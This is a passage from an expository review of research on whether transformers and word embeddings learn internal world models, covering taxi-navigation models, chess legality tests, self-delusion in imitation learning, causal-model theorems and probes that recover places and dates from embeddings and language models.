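| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores partly reflect what the first two models had to predict. A perfect predictor of shortest paths gives almost no probability to a turn that is legal but wasteful, so it scores worse on a test based on legality. This can't explain the shortest-path model's compression score, because the shortest route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

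The gap also affected how well the models handled detours, which Vafa and colleagues forced by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones. When each turn had a 1% chance of replacement, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. When the chance was 75%, none of that model's routes were valid, compared with 74% of the random-walk model's. Taxis in the shortest-path data never go off course, so that model had no examples of recovering from a detour.

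Even the random-walk model failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers drew the map implied by 6,400 of its routes, they got streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much better. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the real street map.

### Looking inside the taxi models

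In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations when a taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. They then located taxis on new rides by finding the intersection whose result most closely matched the model's activations. They counted an intersection as decodable if this worked at least 90% of the time.

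They also tested whether the model uses these representations. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they edited the model's activations to place it at another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the random-walk model then chose the right move from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when they inserted random intersections instead. To test for streets, they trained probes to predict which intersection each possible move would lead to.

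| Training data | Intersections decodable | Intersections where position edits usually work | Next intersection predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

The random-walk model therefore has an accurate map and uses it. The model also represents the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed that information, more than 99% of moves remained legal, but the share of long trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

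Most of the model's illegal moves come from losing track of the taxi's location. The model stores 4,516 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the model can confuse it with another and choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the true one. Many of these confusions don't cause illegal moves, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations.

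Harmful confusions were most common when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. On trips like those behind the reconstructed map, such situations made up 5.4% of all situations but accounted for 57% of the rides that went off the map. They made up only 0.1% of situations on ordinary rides, so even random walks had left a gap in coverage. The test trips started a median of 32 moves from their destinations, compared with 9 for rides like those in training.

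The compression test also measured this weakness. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and found that the model had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair. The 94 pairs failed on later turns, because the test checks 30 continuations and one badly rated turn in any of them fails the pair. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of test rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

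This overturns the claim that the random-walk model has no coherent map. It also shows that a nonsensical map reconstructed from a model's outputs may come from a good internal map that the model sometimes uses incorrectly. But the model still navigates unreliably, making illegal moves on 8.5% of those rides. The large difference between models trained on the different datasets also remains, and it now appears in their internal representations as well as their behaviour.

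Some of that difference could have other causes, because the shortest-path model was much smaller than the other two and trained on far less data. The comparison between noisy shortest paths and random walks is fairer, because those two models were the same size and the noisy-path model trained on more tokens, 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion. But its tokens came from a smaller set of rides repeated five times, so its data was less varied.

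The 12.7% figure also depends on the method used to read the activations. On the shortest-path model, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92% of the time, versus 54% for the method based on averages. The model therefore contains much more information about position than one would infer from the 12.7% figure. However, edits along the probe's directions worked even less often than edits based on the averages, so it is unclear how much of that information the model uses.

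### Strong games and random games

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests and handled forced moves, while a model trained on championship games failed as soon as a move was forced.

The results for chess are less clear. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on six collections of games, using four training methods. Three collections contained random legal games, and the others contained games played by people or chess programs. They call a model sound if its top-rated move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. To look for violations, they had each model play Black against a program that always chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely.

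None of the models was sound, although those trained on the larger collections chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. The attacking program began each game with ten moves taken from the model's own training data. Among models trained only to predict the next token, it forced an error in 97% of games against the one trained on 10 million random games, and in under 40% against the one trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

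The Lichess model's advantage shrank when games started from unfamiliar positions. After 60 random opening moves, 30 by each player, the program forced an error in 86% of games. Even an opponent that moved at random caused an error in 50% of games, up from 11%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on human games tends to return to familiar positions, because it predicts sensible moves as well as legal ones. If so, ordinary play would rarely expose the gaps in what it has learned.

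Records of strong play also do little to help a learner tell bad moves from illegal ones. A good player almost never gives away a queen for nothing and never moves a bishop like a knight, so the data contains few or no examples of either.

But the study doesn't show that random games produce sounder models. The program did better against the model trained on random games than against the Lichess model, even after the random openings. About half of its successes against the random-game model came from false predictions that the game had ended, which are weaker evidence of how well the model knew the moves. Many of the models, especially those trained on the larger collections to predict every legal move, also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in the training data.

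Linear probes decoded the board accurately from most of these models, but the decoded board seemed largely unrelated to the models' moves. In one attack, the program tried to make the probe decode the board incorrectly. Only 19% of the illegal moves it got the Lichess model to make would have been legal on the board as the probe decoded it. However, these probes used the final layer, and the successful edits to the taxi model were in an earlier one, so a representation of the board in an earlier layer might still guide the chess models' moves.

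### The prize and the frog

The taxi data include the destination, and where a turn leads depends only on the map, so nothing hidden affects both the turn and its result. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which something hidden affects both an action and its result.

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The record contains only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so half the entries are "box 1, prize" and half are "box 2, prize". A model trained on this record correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize.

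Now the model plays the game itself by imitating the expert. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, the probability that the prize is in box 1 becomes

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that box. The correct probability is still 0.5, because a random choice gives no evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating one's own choice as evidence a self-delusion.

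The calculation conditions on the action, which means treating it as evidence about whatever caused it. This is right for the expert, whose choice depended on where the prize was. The model's choice did not, so the model should treat it as an intervention. That means leaving its beliefs about everything before the action unchanged and working out only what follows. In the usual notation, do(box 1) marks an intervention:

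P(prize | do(box 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

A learner can't tell from the record of the expert's games which calculation to use. The record would be exactly the same if a hidden mechanism moved the prize into whichever box someone opened, but then a player who guessed would win every time instead of half the time. To determine an uninformed player's chance of winning, the learner also needs to know whether the prize was in place before the choice.

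The same mistake can build up over many actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best becomes

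(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

This probability is higher than the initial 0.20, even though the machine has just failed to pay. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the factors 0.6 and 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.08. In one simulated run, a model that conditioned on its own actions played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. Two of the three runs with this kind of model settled on the wrong machine. In all three runs that treated actions as interventions, the model came to favour the best machine.

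A language model that continues its own text is in a similar position. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author have usually checked, so a name in human-written text is good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model may then treat its own guess as equally good evidence and repeat the claim with more confidence.

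More recordings of experts don't help, because even a perfect model of the record makes this mistake. The problem disappears if the record includes what the expert knew, in this case where the prize is, because conditioning and intervening then give the same answer. Even when that knowledge is left out, the rest of the record often reveals enough of it to make the difference small. For example, a video of someone cooking usually shows what dish they are trying to make.

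Another solution is to have an expert available during training. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model chooses its own actions, and at each step the expert reveals what the right action would have been. The model learns to predict the expert's choice after a history of its own actions, so it learns that those actions are not evidence of hidden knowledge. Recorded demonstrations can't provide this feedback, because if the expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next.

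### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Two theorems address the reverse question of what an agent must have learned if it performs well in many new conditions.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the environment as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. A shift in the environment can set a variable to a fixed value or alter its value by a fixed rule, and several shifts can be mixed at random. The paper proves that if an agent knows which shift has occurred and makes the best decision under every shift, its decisions determine the causal links and probabilities for all the variables that affect its success.

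Decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent should take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. An observer who wants to know the normal chance of rain, p, tells the agent that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The total chance of rain is then q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts taking the umbrella when q passes 0.375, then p must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. To learn about causes, the observer can repeat this while setting other variables. Forcing a barometer's needle to "low" should not change the agent's decisions, while lowering the actual air pressure should.

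The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof could do without this.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent copes with shifts in every relevant variable, including those it can't observe.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions. For example, a variable might change how much the outcome varies but never its average, in which case it wouldn't affect the best decision.

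If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, an observer can recover an approximate causal model that may miss weak causal links. When the agent's performance falls only slightly short of optimal, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall.

This result also implies a limit on what an agent can learn from its training data. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that the data does not identify. For example, medical records that contain only a disease and a symptom could show the same correlation whether the disease caused the symptom or the symptom caused the disease. A treatment that removes the symptom would cure the patient only in the second case. Without further assumptions, no training method can guarantee from these records alone that an agent will cope with such shifts.

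The second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. They prove that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

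√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. Suppose a robot's jump succeeds 70% of the time. A capable robot choosing between "succeed in at most 60 of 100 jumps" and "succeed in more than 60" would pursue the second. Raising the threshold from 60 until the robot switches to the first goal would reveal a success rate of about 70%.

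With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the maximum error is about 0.11 for agents that can handle 51 subgoals and 0.03 for those that can handle 501. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the error with 51 subgoals could be 0.02, twice the true probability. An agent can therefore be fairly competent and still know little about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need to know the probabilities at all, only which action is best.

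This theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random actions in an environment with 20 states. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals.

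Coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose two lamps always change together because the first controls the second. An agent that can operate both lamps might achieve every goal in that room without knowing which lamp controls which, but it would need to know this to adapt if someone cut the wire between them.

Both theorems concern information that an observer could extract from an agent's choices. They don't show that the agent uses this information to plan or that a linear probe could find it. The shortest-path taxi model is consistent with the theorems, because doing well on one kind of route does not require representing the rest of the map.

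*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the second theorem to settings where the agent sees only part of the state. In the three-mode machine without a lamp, such an agent would still never need to distinguish mode A from mode B if its goals concerned only the symbols.

### Learning from other people's experiments

A model trained only on records of other people's actions can still learn about causes if those people ran experiments. Suppose the player in the box game doesn't know where the prize is. The player opens a box at random and, if it contains the frog, opens the other one. In half the records, the first box holds the frog. A model trained on these records would correctly give its own first choice a 0.5 chance of finding the prize. It would also learn to open the other box after finding the frog. The recorded player's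 choices depended only on chance and on what the record shows, so conditioning on a choice gives the same predictions as intervening to make it.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) gives experimental evidence that models can learn strategies for finding and using causal relationships only by observing others' experiments, particularly when the training data also includes explanations in words. The paper argues that language models could therefore learn from text how to experiment, since text contains many descriptions of people testing ideas.

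The experiments used simplified environments, so it is unclear how well this works with ordinary data. According to the paper, confounding is still a problem for passive learners, learning by acting can be much more effective, and models trained partly this way are likely to develop more reliable causal strategies.

Douglas and colleagues tested whether such training reduces self-delusion. They built a game with a 15-switch padlock. The correct positions of ten switches are always the same, but the other five change from game to game. They trained a small transformer on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so in the training data the lock opened as soon as the expert had set the last switch. When the transformer played by itself, it had to guess the five changing positions but still predicted that the lock would open.

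The researchers then trained the model further on its own games, with the failed attempts labelled as failures. By one measure, the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16% to 17%, because the code was still hidden from it. A model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games. Most of what the first model learned about the game therefore came from the experts' records, and training on its own failures corrected its overconfidence.

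The new training data must contain the real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text simply goes back into its training data, the model will learn to confirm its own errors. Neither paper tested this on a full-scale language model.

A second problem arises when a model imitates a mixture of good and bad players. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. They win 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of all games after starting with a diamond, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 after starting with a heart, so only a third of the wins started with a diamond.

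A model that imitates winners will therefore also start with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it always chooses two more diamonds and wins, because every winner who started with a diamond did the same. Its first choice reflects how badly the recorded players would have continued, even though the model itself would continue well. The hidden cause here is the player's skill, which affects both the later moves and the result.

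Training the model on its own winning games corrects this. It starts with a diamond and wins in a third of its games, and starts with a heart and wins in another third, so after one round of retraining it starts with a diamond half the time. The share rises to two thirds after the second round and four fifths after the third. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to the best policy if the original model gives every action some probability. In a test on noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. But if nobody in the card game's training data had ever started with a diamond, and the model never tried it, the model could not learn from its own games that three diamonds always win.

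## Why word statistics contain maps and timelines

Taxi routes reveal a street map because streets limit where a driver can turn. Newspaper text is less closely tied to geography, and few articles give the coordinates of the cities they mention. But journalists tend to mention neighbouring cities together, since neighbours share storms, sports leagues and employers. Counting how often pairs of city names appear together therefore gives a rough substitute for a table of distances between cities.

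### Maps from newspapers and novels

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested this idea on 50 large American cities, using samples from three newspapers. Their method, latent semantic analysis, represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, and words that occur in similar paragraphs get similar lists. They arranged the cities on a plane so that cities with similar lists were close together. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map, allowing for shifting, turning and resizing, was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Students in Memphis who marked the cities from memory scored 0.56, though they did much better than the newspapers on latitude and longitude separately.

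News stories often open with the name of a city and its state, so shared state names might explain some of this. Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the analysis by counting how often the city names appeared within a few words of each other in a huge collection of web text. The correlation was still 0.32. The low scores were partly due to the method's settings. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, raised the scores for all three newspapers above 0.6 by changing settings such as the minimum article length.

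The approach even works for fictional places. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that co-occurrences of city names in Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted where the cities lie in Middle-earth. Presumably this is because travelling characters reach nearby places one after another, so the story mentions those places close together.

### From pair counts to a circle of seasons

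*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why pair counts produce maps and predicts the shapes that should appear. The theory concerns static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words near it.

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall frequency of word i. If words appeared independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence is

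Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance would predict, 1 when they appear together three times that often, and −2 when they never appear together.

Standard embedding algorithms approximately look for vectors whose dot products match M. The solution comes from M's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that M multiplies by a constant called the eigenvalue. With each eigenvector scaled to length 1, a word's coordinate from that eigenvector is its entry times the square root of the eigenvalue's size. Vectors with only d dimensions use the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

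The four seasons make a small example. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for adjacent seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Four patterns reproduce themselves when multiplied by this table:

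| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 |

For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the winter row and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the spring row.

The pattern with eigenvalue 2.2 is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 put winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains no dates. The shape is a circle because the two eigenvalues are equal, and they are equal because the table has the same structure for every season. The remaining pattern raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found a similar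 saddle in real embeddings of the twelve months.

### Waves along a hidden coordinate

The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 are a cosine wave and a sine wave that complete one cycle a year, and the last pattern completes two. Karkada and colleagues prove that such waves appear whenever equally spaced words on a ring satisfy an assumption called translation symmetry:

Mᵢⱼ = C(distance between xᵢ and xⱼ)

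Here x is the hidden coordinate, such as a date or a position on a map, and C is any well-behaved function. The assumption means that April and June appear together as often, relative to chance, as September and November, because both pairs are two months apart. In English Wikipedia, month pairs fit the assumption well, and C fell roughly exponentially with the time between the months.

For C = exp(−distance/σ), where σ sets how quickly co-occurrence fades, the size of each wave in the embedding is proportional to

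√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

Here k measures how fast the wave oscillates. Slow waves are therefore the largest and give the embedding its overall shape, while faster ones add ripples.

Years form a line rather than a ring, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave is low for early years and high for late ones. The next is high in the middle of the period and low at both ends. Plotting one against the other gives an open arch, and Wikipedia embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020 have this shape. They also have kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that co-occurrence no longer depends only on the interval between dates.

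A linear probe can recover the year from these waves because it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If time runs from −1 to 1 and σ is 0.5, the slowest wave accounts for about 92% of the variance in the date, so the probe needs only that wave to reach a high R².

Greater precision requires many more waves. For evenly spaced words without edges, Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components (waves) the embedding keeps and D is the number of hidden coordinates. Halving this upper bound takes about twice as many components for a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2).

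### Erasing the months' own pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on sentences that mention two months. They replaced every month–month entry in Wikipedia's co-occurrence table with 0, as if months appeared together only by chance, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the erased entries.

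The information survived in the months' relations with other words. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose we erase every entry between two seasons in the earlier example but keep their co-occurrence with four other words:

| | Snow | Blossom | Beach | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
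| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 1.2 for winter and spring but 0.9 for winter and summer. Adjacent seasons therefore still resemble each other more than opposite ones do, so their order can be recovered.

The limited number of dimensions also matters, because it makes the vectors keep the patterns that the most words share. With enough dimensions, the vectors could also reproduce the erased entries as zeros. In the researchers' model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erasure always affects the same 144 entries. The erasure therefore hardly changes the waves when the seasonal vocabulary is large enough.

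Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months in a small version of the experiment. The words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore it.

Karkada and colleagues describe the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the edit was milder. Deleting those sentences would push the month–month entries towards −2, not 0, and would also remove some of the months' co-occurrences with other words. Their theory predicts that the circle would survive any change to the month–month entries alone, if there are enough seasonal words. The result supports the earlier warning that deleting every sentence that states a town's location may not hide that location.

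### Where the compass directions come from

If co-occurrence depends only on distance, M has the same ambiguity as the surveyor's table, because it stays the same when the map is moved, turned or mirrored. The orientation therefore comes from the probe's labels here too. So does the scale, because doubling every distance leaves M unchanged if σ also doubles. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged that their method could not distinguish the real map from one with north and south reversed.

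The same applies to timelines. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) look for a time axis in commercial embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. They take a few early texts and a few late ones, such as presidential speeches, use the difference between the two groups' vectors as the axis, and rank other texts along it. The dated examples determine which direction in the embedding counts as time and which end is late.

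Labelled examples can also make a map more accurate. Recchia and Louwerse gave their method the true positions of 49 cities and had it place the fiftieth, repeating this for every city. The average correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.68 with the best settings, but it depended much less on the choice of settings. In another test they used 1,283 labelled places and far more text, and the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.91.

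Real text contains some information about orientation because it includes the names of the compass points. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, took word embeddings of 25 European capitals in eight languages. They scored each capital by its similarity to "North" minus its similarity to "South", and did the same for "East" and "West". Real latitude explained 24% of the variation in the north–south scores, and real longitude explained 10% of the variation in the east–west scores. A Europe mirrored north to south would fit the same text only if "north" and "south" also swapped meanings. Labels therefore supply all of the orientation for a table of city pairs, but only part of it for a model trained on ordinary text.

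### What pair counts fail to capture

The theory also implies that embeddings will miss any property that doesn't affect which words appear together. If the co-occurrence of town names depended on the towns' positions but not their altitudes, changing the altitudes would leave M and the vectors the same. A probe could then predict altitude only as far as it correlates with position, for example because one region is mountainous. If altitude had a slight effect on co-occurrence, it would produce a pattern with a small eigenvalue, which a short vector might leave out and noise in the counts could hide.

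If every pair of seasons is equally common, the vectors no longer encode even the seasons' positions in the calendar. Suppose M is 0.4 for any two different seasons. The eigenvalues are then 2.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the seasons become the corners of a regular tetrahedron, each equally far from the others.

Avery, Goldstone and Jones ran a similar test with invented maps of 20 cities in *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2020). They generated text containing only statements such as "A is north of B" or "A is near B", then used four standard methods based on word statistics to reconstruct the maps. When statements about nearby cities were more frequent, 23 of 24 reconstructed maps matched the original significantly better than chance. When statements about all pairs were equally frequent, only 2 of 24 did. Unlike the text in the Wikipedia experiment, this text contained no other words that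 could reveal where the cities were.

The statements about compass directions still constrained the map tightly, so the failure came from methods that rely on how often words appear together. Avery and colleagues report that another model, which stores each statement and compares cities by their relations to other cities, reconstructed the maps accurately from the same text. A language model can likewise use word order and explicit statements, so it may be able to learn a property that counts of word pairs don't capture. It would need to learn the property from sentences that state or imply it, and its success may depend on how often those sentences appear.

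Fine detail should also be hard to recover, because it depends on the smallest waves. Borders can make this worse. If towns in the same country share most of their vocabulary however far apart they are, M will show which country a town is in but little about where in that country it is. Consistent with this, *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that both static embeddings and language models order places poorly within a country.

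### How well the predictions hold in language models

Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. They gave it short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activations at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve, as predicted. For the 48 contiguous American states, they also used EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that produces vectors for whole texts. In both models, the strongest patterns varied gradually across the country, much like those calculated from distance alone.

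The theory also leaves some differences unexplained. Gemma 2 2B processes years digit by digit, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resembled one another. Its strongest pattern for the states separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers left this pattern out of the comparison. Context also affected where the model placed "May". Given only the names of the months, the model placed it off the circle, probably because the word is also a verb. When the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, this distortion faded from layer to layer.

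The theory predicts shapes better than sizes. Even for word embeddings, it usually gets the absolute size of the waves wrong, because it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has many. For the states, the researchers chose the two parameters of the distance formula by eye, though they report that the patterns depend little on this choice.

The match with Gemma is good evidence that pair statistics influence the shape of a language model's representations, but a model could also form a circle of months for other reasons, such as having to answer questions about dates. To test this, researchers could change how a whole family of seasonal words co-occurs, train a new model on the altered text and see whether its circle changes as predicted. Removing the months' co-occurrences would not settle the question, because the theory predicts that the circle would survive.

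## Probing language models for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of locations and dates in the Llama-2 language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They collected six lists of names, three with locations and three with dates, and left out many obscure entries. For example, their list of places around the world included only those whose Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years.

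They ran each name through the model and recorded the activations at its last token, layer by layer. They then fitted a ridge probe, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. If A is a table with one row of activations per name, and Y contains the true coordinates or dates, the probe's weights W minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The penalty makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns, which is a risk because even the smallest Llama-2 model produces 4,096 numbers per name. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength.

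| Names | Number | Property | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Rank error, 70B model: ordinary test / block left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.12 / 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
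| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.11 / 0.12 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.18 / 0.20 |

The R² values come from a layer 60% of the way through each model. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, and asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim to have found a full world model, which would also have to represent causes and change.

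Other models gave similar results. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, found that even very small models contain a rough world map, which improves as models get larger. Errors tended to be larger in countries named less often in the training text, although this correlation was mild. Larger models did better on every continent, but their errors were more unequal between countries. For example, if the typical error falls from 1,000 to 300 kilometres in one country and from 2,000 to 1,000 in another, both improve, but the second country's error goes from twice the first's to more than three times.

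### How a list of countries can look like a map

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that their probe could produce a convincing map even if the model stored no positions, only a separate feature for each country. The probe could give the feature for France a weight equal to the average latitude of French places, and do the same for every other country. The map's geometry would then come entirely from the researcher's labels.

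A probe that predicts only the average latitude of each place's country can score very well. Suppose half of all places are in a country with an average latitude of 10 degrees and half are in one with an average of 50, and latitudes within each country have a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The variance between countries is 20² = 400 and the variance within them is 4² = 16, so the probe has an R² of 400/416 = 0.96.

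To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then applied them to that country. If the model had only unrelated country features, a probe trained without French places could not locate France. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. This share is the rank error in the table, and chance is 0.5.

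The error on countries the probe had not seen was 0.16, more than double the ordinary error but far better than chance. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction from the centre of the data but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, because features for larger regions could produce the same result. For example, if the model marks both French and Spanish places as European, a probe trained on Spanish places will also put France in Europe.

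Leaving a century out of the probes' training data hardly affected the results for historical figures. Leaving out a New York borough brought the error close to chance, so there is little sign of a detailed city map. The probes also mostly worked on kinds of entity they had not seen, such as landmarks after training on cities, but did much worse on a type of artwork left out of training.

### The same names without a language model

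Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found only limited geographic information in small language models. Barenholtz notes that these models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than static embeddings did. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier study covered only a few hundred cities and much smaller models, but they did not test static embeddings on their own lists.

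Barenholtz did so for the world's places and the historical figures, using the original split between training and test names. The simplest version represented each name as the average of its words' static vectors. Depending on the embedding, these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.88 and 0.79.

An average of word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name, and it mixes in unrelated uses of each word. Feuerstein and colleagues found that their method badly misplaced the Statue of Liberty, perhaps because the world has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. An algorithm computes each article's vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it shares links with. The table compares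 the methods on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an article vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, year of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
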